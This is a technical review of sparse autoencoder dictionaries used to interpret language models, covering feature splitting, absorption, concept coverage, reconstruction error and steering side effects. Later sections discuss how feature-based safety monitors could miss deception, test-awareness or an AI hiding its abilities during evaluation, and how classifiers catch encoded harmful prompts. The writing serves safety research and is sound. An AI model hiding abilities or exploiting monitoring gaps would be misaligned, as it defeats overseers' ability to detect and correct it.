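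*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) improved the labels instead. It used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where writers tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag as its label if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. On several of the sites, features labelled this way scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study. This comparison favours features, because LoRA was scored on the old concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

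Filtering by output score made only a modest difference in this study, which suggests that bad labels were a large part of the problem in AxBench. With better labels, features introduced the concept almost as well as prompts did, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that were less fluent or relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and recommend it for checking labels in research rather than for products.

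Competing methods have also improved. In *AxBench*, LoRA scored about 0.64 on the smaller Gemma 2 model, while features scored between 0.15 and 0.18. By November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reported 0.914 for LoRA on that model. Features therefore still perform much worse than competing methods when users know in advance what the model should do and can write a prompt or collect examples. Their main advantage, which Templeton and colleagues emphasised, is that a dictionary can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for.

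### Predicting side effects

Recent steering research has paid more attention to feature choice and to the off-target effects that Anthropic found. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it, and that adding related features produced by feature splitting can help. This fits what Templeton and colleagues suspected, that a feature clamped alone needs an extreme value because the features usually active with it are inactive. Spreading the change over several features might achieve the same effect with less damage.

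*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures the effects of steering on behaviour in general, where Anthropic measured them for bias. It tests how steering one behaviour changes 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, after checking how far each can be steered before the text deteriorates. *STR* (2026) tries to prevent side effects by replacing part of a layer with a sparse network trained to preserve other behaviours during steering.

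*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether simple statistics can predict, before a feature is changed, how consistently it will push the output in one direction across contexts and how much it will disturb other features. Both were partly predictable, but the useful statistics differed between models and dictionaries. A rule learned on an open model might therefore fail on Claude, so Anthropic would have to measure the side effects there directly.

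## Which features lie close together

Concepts with related meanings might have similar directions inside a model. To look for this pattern, Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and it equals the dot product here because feature directions have length one. In two dimensions, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a similarity of $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a similarity of 0.6. Such high values are much rarer in many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

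Features with similar directions usually activate on similar text, though not always. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two dictionaries of features for GPT-2, a small open model. Among pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variance in how similarly the features activated.

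### Three neighbourhoods

Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, lie near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, as is the feature for Solano County, which is near the city. Features for places related to the bridge only as tourist destinations, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

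The features near an immunology feature, 1M/533737, form clusters. One cluster concerns weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them. Features for particular illnesses, such as colds and flu, lie on one side of it, followed by features for immune responses and then for the organs involved. Features for microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, lie on the other side, along with features for techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for legal and social immunity lies well apart from the rest. Legal immunity, such as a diplomat's immunity from prosecution, has little to do with the immune system, so these features may be nearby because the model connects both with protection, or just because they share a word.

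The third neighbourhood surrounds 1M/284095, the inner-conflict feature from the "forgotten" word example. This neighbourhood doesn't divide cleanly into clusters, but features for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and far from those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the distance between features roughly matches how related their concepts are. The examples fit this, but the team chose the three features and described the clusters by eye. People who already know that certain features lie close together can usually find a theme in their labels. The team could have tested whether the themes are real by mixing in randomly chosen features and asking people to pick them out.

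The published maps also flatten many dimensions into two using UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but can distort longer distances. The gap between medical and legal immunity may therefore be larger or smaller than it looks. The cosine similarities don't depend on the map.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) makes the missing comparison with chance, but for other dictionaries. It groups features that tend to activate on the same text and finds that the features in each group also lie together far more than they would if their directions were random. Features for mathematics and code, for example, form a region of their own. On a smaller scale, some sets of four features form parallelograms or trapezoids, like "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". The features as a whole are spread unevenly across directions, most unevenly in the middle layers. If the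 same is true of Claude 3 Sonnet, even unrelated features will be closer together than random directions.

Two features can also be close because they are near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that the features accounting for the largest share of total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than others. A dense group of features therefore does not necessarily mean that the model makes fine distinctions there.

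### One San Francisco feature becomes eleven

The neighbourhoods also show feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace a single feature as the dictionary grows. The 1M dictionary has one San Francisco feature, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen feature splitting in their one-layer model, where a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

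Other features in the larger dictionaries have no counterpart in the smaller ones. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the 1M dictionary has nothing similar there, and the 1M features closest to the group seem unrelated to earthquakes. A larger dictionary can thus split concepts that a smaller one has or add new ones.

The 34M dictionary has about 12 times as many alive features as the 1M dictionary. If every feature had split into eleven, as the San Francisco feature did, few would have been left for new concepts such as earthquakes. The San Francisco feature therefore probably split more than most, though the paper doesn't report an average.

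Leask and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding a feature that carries new information makes the smaller dictionary's copy of the activations more accurate, while adding one similar to a feature already there counts the same information twice and makes the copy worse. Of 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later summarised the finding in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, writing that one feature in three is new when a dictionary doubles in size.

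### Why broad features develop gaps

Splitting could mean that the model itself distinguishes eleven aspects of San Francisco, but the sparsity penalty can produce the same result. Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra by two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, and that every passage about algebra is also about mathematics. Its activation on such a passage is $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}$. A dictionary can represent this in two ways:

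| Features active on an algebra passage | Copy of the activation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algebra, each at strength 1 | Exact | 2 |
| One combined feature with direction $(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$, at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | Exact | 1.41 |

Training favours a feature that combines mathematics and algebra because its penalty is lower. The general mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra, which is called feature absorption. If geometry, topology and the other branches also get combined features, the general feature never activates, and it has split completely.

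In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in one of its dictionaries activates on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 activates instead. When the researchers ablated 1085, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from 1085 and ablated only the rest, there was little effect. Feature 1085 was therefore indicating the first letter of "short" in place of feature 6510.

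Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the broad feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. However, they tested only first letters, which are fixed for each word, and abstract concepts often overlap less neatly.

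The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only a narrow family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general argument. In an ideally trained dictionary with an L1 penalty, no feature activates only when another feature is active, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" feature therefore can't coexist with a "dog" feature that activates for every dog. If a dictionary could grow without limit, splitting could continue until each data point had its own feature.

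Dorrell shows that this result also applies to the loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet, although the theory assumes an ideal encoder. A check of about 14 million feature pairs in a real GPT-2 dictionary found no violations. Splitting is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the broader concept. Even if Claude 3 Sonnet had a single representation of San Francisco, its 34M dictionary would probably still divide it.

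### Whether the features are the model's own units

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its features can be divided further. They argue that sparse autoencoders don't find such a set. Small dictionaries are incomplete, as the missing "make sure" feature shows, and larger ones contain features that seem to be combinations.

To look for combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels for the parts and asked it to pick the original feature out of five.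 It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

This shows that directions have meaningful parts, but it does not prove that the model divides them that way. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. A model might also represent Einstein as a single unit with a direction close to the one for scientists, since that would help it apply information about scientists to him.

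Another way to test for canonical features is to train a dictionary twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the same model and data each time and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the direction. Only 30 percent of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the smaller Pythia-160M. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Some features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear, accurate labels.

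These dictionaries used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries used the L1 penalty, which gives more consistent results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary. The paper called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a match and unstable if at most 5 percent did.

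| Method | Average active features | Variance captured | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The 30 percent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for an L1 dictionary of the same size. But the 34M dictionary is about 2,000 times as large as the ones in this table, and Templeton and colleagues don't report training a second one for comparison. Stability also can't rule out absorption, because the same penalty could produce the same gaps in every run.

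In their main experiment, which used 96 TopK dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions than stable ones. Many of these unstable features responded to pieces of words. Although individual features changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space, which suggests that each dictionary divided the same information differently. The researchers cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) for the related explanation that a concept occupying several dimensions can be divided into features in more than one valid way.

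### The case for shared features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the idea that models have basic features of their own. The theory predicts that, if such features exist, a small dictionary will recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones. Broad features that disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually return.

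The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionary with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions. A feature for words starting with "a" became less reliable in medium-sized dictionaries but recovered in larger ones. The largest dictionary had both broad and narrow features, such as those for food, potatoes and hash browns.

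This is good evidence that dictionaries don't divide activations arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence against absorption, because a broad feature can keep the same direction while failing to activate on some of its examples, as in the mathematics example, where $\mathbf{m}$ never changes. The dictionaries also used TopK, which limits how many features are active but doesn't penalise their strength. If enough features can be active, combining mathematics and algebra has no benefit under TopK. An L1 penalty always favours the combination, so the broad features might not return in a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

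### Choosing a resolution

Even if no dictionary is canonical, several can be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying different sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Someone studying how a model answers questions about California may need only one San Francisco feature, while someone studying how it tells Alcatraz from the Presidio needs more. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself. A dictionary with separate features for capital and lower-case L is still easy to use if researchers find both, but absorption is worse because it leaves hidden gaps in what a feature detects.

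Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep several resolutions in one dictionary. Their Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the features in a fixed order and train the first few to copy the activation without the others. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the copy made with only the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of increasing sizes. The early features have to stay broad, because they must work without the narrow ones.

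In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption and made it easier to detect or erase a chosen concept, but the copies became slightly less accurate. These results suggest that better training can avoid much of the problem. However, the researchers choose the sizes or draw them at random, so the dictionary's levels are not necessarily levels that the model uses.

### Looking for one "deception" feature

Because features split in larger dictionaries, a large dictionary is unlikely to have one feature for all deception. The catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet lists ten features under deception and social manipulation, and a larger dictionary would probably have more. To monitor deception, researchers would have to choose a set of these features, and choose again for each new dictionary.

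A feature with a broad label such as "deception" could also have gaps. If the dictionary had a separate feature for AI systems that lie to their users, the general feature might stay inactive in those cases. Nobody has shown that this happens in Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper on the model's features came out four months before Chanin and colleagues named the problem, and doesn't test for it.

Checking the nearest neighbours might not reveal the gap. Feature 1085, for "short", had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it could still supply the missing information because it activated about five times as strongly as the broad feature normally would. A narrow feature that had absorbed deception could be just as far from the general deception feature.

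*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that when a concept splits into several features, no single one accounts for the concept's full effect on the model's computation. Setting one deception feature to zero could therefore leave most of the model's representation of deception intact.

For a concept with plenty of labelled examples, a linear probe may be a better choice than a dictionary feature. Chanin and colleagues found that no dictionary feature recognised first letters as well as a probe did. But reliable examples of a model deceiving someone are much harder to collect than words that start with S.

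## How many known concepts had a feature

The 34M dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco, but none for some other places that Claude 3 Sonnet knows well. To see how common such gaps are, Templeton and colleagues chose families of concepts that people can list in full, such as the boroughs of London or the chemical elements, and checked whether each member had a dedicated feature. The dictionary's coverage of a family is the share of its members that have one.

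### The coverage test

Each test started with a prompt that ended in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". The team took the five features most active on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each, based on the text that activates it. A person then read the labels. The concept counted as covered if at least one label described it, or some part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

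The team illustrated their cutoff with Richard Feynman. A label about physicists of the mid-20th century "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one that said "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass. They said most cases were much clearer.

In close cases, then, the result depends on a model's choice of words. The test can also miss a dedicated feature if it ranks sixth on the last token or activates only earlier in the name. And because a single prompt can't measure sensitivity, the test can count a feature that has the right label but stays inactive on most text about the concept.

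The clearest gap between what Claude 3 Sonnet knew and the features found was for London boroughs. The model could list all the boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them, or roughly 19 of the 32, in the 34M dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. Coverage rose with dictionary size, and they thought larger dictionaries might extract more of these features.

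Some of the boroughs may be missing because other places share their names. Camden and Greenwich are also towns in the United States, and a feature that responds to every place called Greenwich would probably get a label that fails the test.

### The frequency threshold

The team next asked why some concepts have a feature and others don't. Chemical elements that people often write about almost always had one, while elements that the training text rarely or never mentioned did not. To measure this relationship, the team took 100 to 200 concepts each from elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They preferred single-word names with few other meanings and chose concepts ranging from very common to very rare. They then counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

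In every category, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across categories, and for all three dictionaries it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. When the team rescaled the frequencies by each dictionary's number of alive features, the results for all three fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

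About 35 percent of the features in the 34M dictionary are alive, so the threshold is near

$$\frac{1}{0.35 \times 33{,}554{,}432} \approx \frac{1}{11.7\ \text{million}} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one mention in about 12 million tokens. For the 4M dictionary it is near one mention in 2.7 million tokens, and for the 1M dictionary near one in a million. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 85 times as many as the largest one has.

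The number of alive features is uncertain near the threshold. Even a perfectly working feature for something that appears at random once per 11.7 million tokens would have about a 43 percent chance ($e^{-10/11.7}$) of staying inactive over the 10 million tokens used to identify dead features. Most features also activate on related text, which lowers that chance, but some of the "dead" features in the 34M dictionary may just activate rarely.

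### Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, including the words of a language, the $n$th most common item is roughly $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. The millionth concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, one with $N$ working features reaches down to the $N$th concept, whose frequency is

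$$f_N \approx \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

This explains why the threshold falls in proportion to $1/N$, but not why it is so close to $1/N$ itself, since that depends on $f_1$, the frequency of the most common concept.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a reason for the order. Suppose that each occurrence of a concept adds a loss of 1 if the dictionary has no feature for it, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it does. A feature for a concept with frequency $p_i$ then reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so a dictionary with $N$ features has the lowest loss when they represent the $N$ most common concepts.

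The actual frequencies of concepts may not follow Zipf's law closely. In two dictionaries for Gemma 2, Michaud and colleagues found that the frequency of the $n$th most active feature fell more slowly than $1/n$, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 instead of −1. But absorption or splitting could make feature frequencies differ from concept frequencies.

The same paper describes how a growing dictionary might stop finding new concepts. It can keep adding directions to cover a single representation with several dimensions, such as the circle for the days of the week. Each direction then covers a shorter arc, and each addition lowers the loss a little. If the circle is common enough, adding a direction to it can lower the loss more than adding a feature for something rare. In one simulation with a single representation of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

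Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. They trained dictionaries on artificial shapes whose strength varied, as it seems to in real models, and the dictionaries stopped adding features after about two per dimension. This result is their best argument that the problem is small.

The regular threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet can't show whether the problem occurs there. Under the model's assumptions, if the loss on such a shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features, with $\beta$ small enough to cause the problem, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. The researchers measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for some shapes, and $N^{-1.05}$ would be very hard to tell from $1/N$.

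### What a missing feature shows

The dictionary may still represent a London borough that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can refer to a specific thing by combining broader features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A borough could be represented by a combination of features for London, a compass direction and a local landmark.

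Alternatively, the middle layer may have no separate direction for the borough. The model can list the boroughs, so the information is somewhere in its weights, but it may appear in the activations only in later layers, or only when it is needed to answer a question.

A linear probe could help tell these cases apart. Researchers would train one probe to recognise a missing borough from the original activations and another from the dictionary's reconstruction of them. If both worked, a combination of features would be carrying the information. If only the first worked, the dictionary would have lost it. The paper reports no such comparison, so the 60 percent figure covers only boroughs with a dedicated feature, and the dictionary may be able to express more.

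The frequencies are also rough, because the team searched for each name with a space on either side. As they note, this counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal. It also misses any name followed by a comma or a full stop, which must be a sizeable share. These errors matter little when frequencies range over several orders of magnitude, but they could easily move the threshold from slightly below $1/N$ to slightly above it.

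A more serious difficulty is that the dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's own, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. If such a concept has no feature, the model may never have formed a clear representation of it, or it may have one that appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training for the dictionary to learn it. The frequency study can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second is a fault of the dictionary.

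An experiment on Gemma 2B better separates concepts the model doesn't represent from those a dictionary misses. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from a general dictionary of 16,384 features. They trained one copy further on ordinary web text and another on passages from the same collection that resembled a small sample of physics papers. The second copy had features for many more of the rare words in physics. The model and the number of features were the same, so Gemma must already have represented something about these words that the general dictionary had missed. However, the experiment counted a word if it was among the ten that some feature promotes most strongly, which doesn't prove that the feature represents it.

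Rarity has a similar effect in dictionaries for image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that the feature that best matched "purple underparts" in a collection of bird photographs retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that trait. The paper attributes this to the collection having very few such birds.

### Unexplained reconstruction error

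The dictionaries' reconstructions of the activations leave up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, but this figure is only loosely related to the share of concepts the dictionaries lack. A feature of strength $a$ that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens adds roughly $pa^2$ to the average squared length of the activations. A million features of the same strength that each occur once in a billion tokens would together add $0.001a^2$, a tenth of what a single feature active on 1 percent of tokens adds. A dictionary could lack all million of them and still reconstruct the activations almost as accurately.

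Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, which appeared with frequencies from about one in 16 to one in 300,000. Each autoencoder had 3,200 features, the same as the true number. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, somewhat more than the minimum reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

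Frequency was not the only cause, because when every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them but the other three designs still found almost none. The experiment also left out the L1 design that Anthropic used, so its percentages can't serve as estimates for Claude. But its finding that a dictionary can copy data well and still be incomplete does carry over. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 200 dictionaries copied artificial data almost perfectly but none recovered the full set of true features.

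A dictionary that reconstructs its input more accurately can have worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features that overlap, form hierarchies and follow a Zipf-like distribution. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features best but reconstructed the input poorly. A design that picks its features one after another reconstructed it more accurately by using chance overlaps between directions. No design performed perfectly, even though the data met every assumption behind the method.

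On real models, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and split each error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ into two parts:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{n}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ gives the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the remaining error. If a dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, that direction should appear mainly in the linear part of the error, because it is present in $\mathbf{x}$ but missing from the dictionary's reconstruction.

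The linear part accounted for about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent between dictionaries. It shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given level of sparsity. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the two parts separately, the one for the nonlinear part copied its input less accurately and had features that were harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

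If Claude's dictionaries behave the same way, adding features would remove only part of the missing 35 percent. Some of the rest may come from representations that are not single directions, and some from the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, neither of which is a missing concept. The nonlinear part still affects what the model does, because Engels and colleagues found that leaving it out harmed the model's predictions in proportion to the size of that part.

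### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues believed they were far from finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and they had no estimate of the total. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, made a rough calculation in the company's July 2024 update. The largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah reasoned that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, most of them far rarer.

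This estimate assumes that everything the model knows about has its own feature, which the New York City example puts in doubt. There may not be a fixed total number of features, since in Dorrell's theory features keep splitting as long as a dictionary grows.

The cost rises faster than the number of features. It is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training text. If a dictionary has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the text must grow in proportion to the number of features as well, so that

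$$\text{cost} \propto N \times N = N^2 .$$

Going from 11.7 million alive features to a billion in one layer would then take about 7,000 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding a full set of features for every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient methods.

Two years later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes training a full set of dictionaries for a large model as highly resource-intensive. The paper covers dictionaries that Alibaba researchers trained for the company's open Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 features. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the set covers only the first nine layers.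 If the threshold found in Claude applied to these models, a dictionary with 65,000 alive features would have an even chance of covering a concept mentioned once in 65,000 tokens.

### Learning rare features with less data

One way to reduce the training needed is to learn more from each rare example. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that ordinary training learns rare features slowly because the average signal that adjusts a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. A feature active once in a billion tokens therefore gets a signal a million times weaker than one active once in a thousand. The paper's method divides the signal by this frequency. It improved the learning of rare features on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test, with as many dictionary entries as true features. It is unknown whether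 the method helps as much on a large language model, and no correction can help with a concept that never appears in the training text.

Another way is to give up on completeness and train a dictionary for one subject, as Muhamed and colleagues did for physics. Starting with only 9,200 tokens from physics papers, they used a search program to find 13.9 million tokens of related text. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that specialising also helped in medicine. Dictionaries trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B left smaller errors than general ones, and less of the remaining error was linear. By the reasoning of Engels and colleagues, the specialised dictionaries had picked up directions that the general ones missed.

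Muhamed and colleagues also changed what the training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a dictionary can do well while failing completely on a few unusual passages. They replaced the average over $N$ examples with a "tilted" loss,

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the examples with the largest losses dominate. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but with $t = 5$ the tilted loss is about 2.86. Dictionaries trained this way covered more rare concepts, although their features gave less precise control over individual ones.

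### Gaps in safety monitoring

Olah remarks that features matter less when they are very rare. That is true for a model's average performance, but a dangerous act can matter a lot even if it happens once in a billion tokens. Muhamed and colleagues give the same reason for focusing on the worst cases instead of the average.

Whether a concept gets a feature may also depend on how often it appears in the dictionary's training text, rather than how often it comes up when the model is used. A thought such as "the person giving me this task is testing me" may be very rare in web pages but fairly common in a model undergoing safety tests. A dictionary trained without conversations, as Anthropic's were, could lack a feature for this thought even if the model often represents it. Dorrell's results lend some support to this idea, since real dictionaries met the conditions for an ideal dictionary on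 their own training data but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar.

A monitor might still detect a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, if the dictionary has no feature for an AI system that hides its abilities during a test, features for concealment, examinations and AI might activate together. But the monitor would have to look for that combination, and an essay about cheating in schools that use AI would also trigger it. Researchers who looked only for a feature with the right label would find none, or would settle for the broad concealment feature, which would produce many false alarms.

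Targeted dictionaries can fill gaps that researchers know about. Muhamed and colleagues mention detecting deception as a possible use, but their method needs an initial sample of the subject, and examples of deceptive models are scarce. A general dictionary needs no such sample, but the frequency study suggests that it will mostly find common concepts.

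## Whether safety-relevant features activate when a model misbehaves

Templeton and colleagues were more interested in when Claude 3 Sonnet's features for deception or weapons activate, for example during jailbreaks, than in whether the model had such features. Their paper examined only one false statement, the model's claim to have forgotten a word.

To study this question, some later researchers have collected texts already sorted into harmful and harmless, or honest and dishonest, and measured how well features tell them apart, which lets them calculate error rates. Others have recorded which features activate while a model works and investigated anything suspicious, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

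### Classifiers for prompts about biological weapons

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first controlled test in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts related to biological weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's question about pneumonia. Some classifiers used feature activations, and others used the model's raw activations. Most were logistic regressions, linear classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful.

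A prompt has many tokens, but the classifier needs a single number for each feature. The researchers tried the feature's activation at the last token, $T$, and its highest activation anywhere in the prompt:

$$F_i^{last} = a_i(T), \qquad F_i^{max} = \max_{t \le T} a_i(t).$$

The team used two language models, a research model with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Sonnet dictionary had a million features but differed from the original paper's 1M dictionary because the team had added synthetic biology text to its training data. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one called "human", which people presumably wrote.

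On the synthetic sets, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better when the classifier used the highest activation across the prompt. On the human set, using the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations slightly outperformed the features. The researchers were not sure why. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token, so it may have learned peculiarities of the synthetic prompts. Real users' prompts probably resemble the human set more closely, so that result is more relevant to a working safeguard.

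The best result for features came from prompts the researchers had translated into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64. On these prompts, the chance that a classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 0.96 with features and 0.90 with raw activations, a larger gap than on the same prompts in their original form. The post doesn't state which of the two models was used. In another example, the raw-activation classifier began to misclassify a harmless question about pneumonia as harmful when it was full of misspellings and abbreviations, while the feature classifier still classified it correctly.

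This supports the idea that features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs, but their advantage over raw activations may not be general. In Gallifant and colleagues' later tests on toxic text in five languages, the two scored almost the same.

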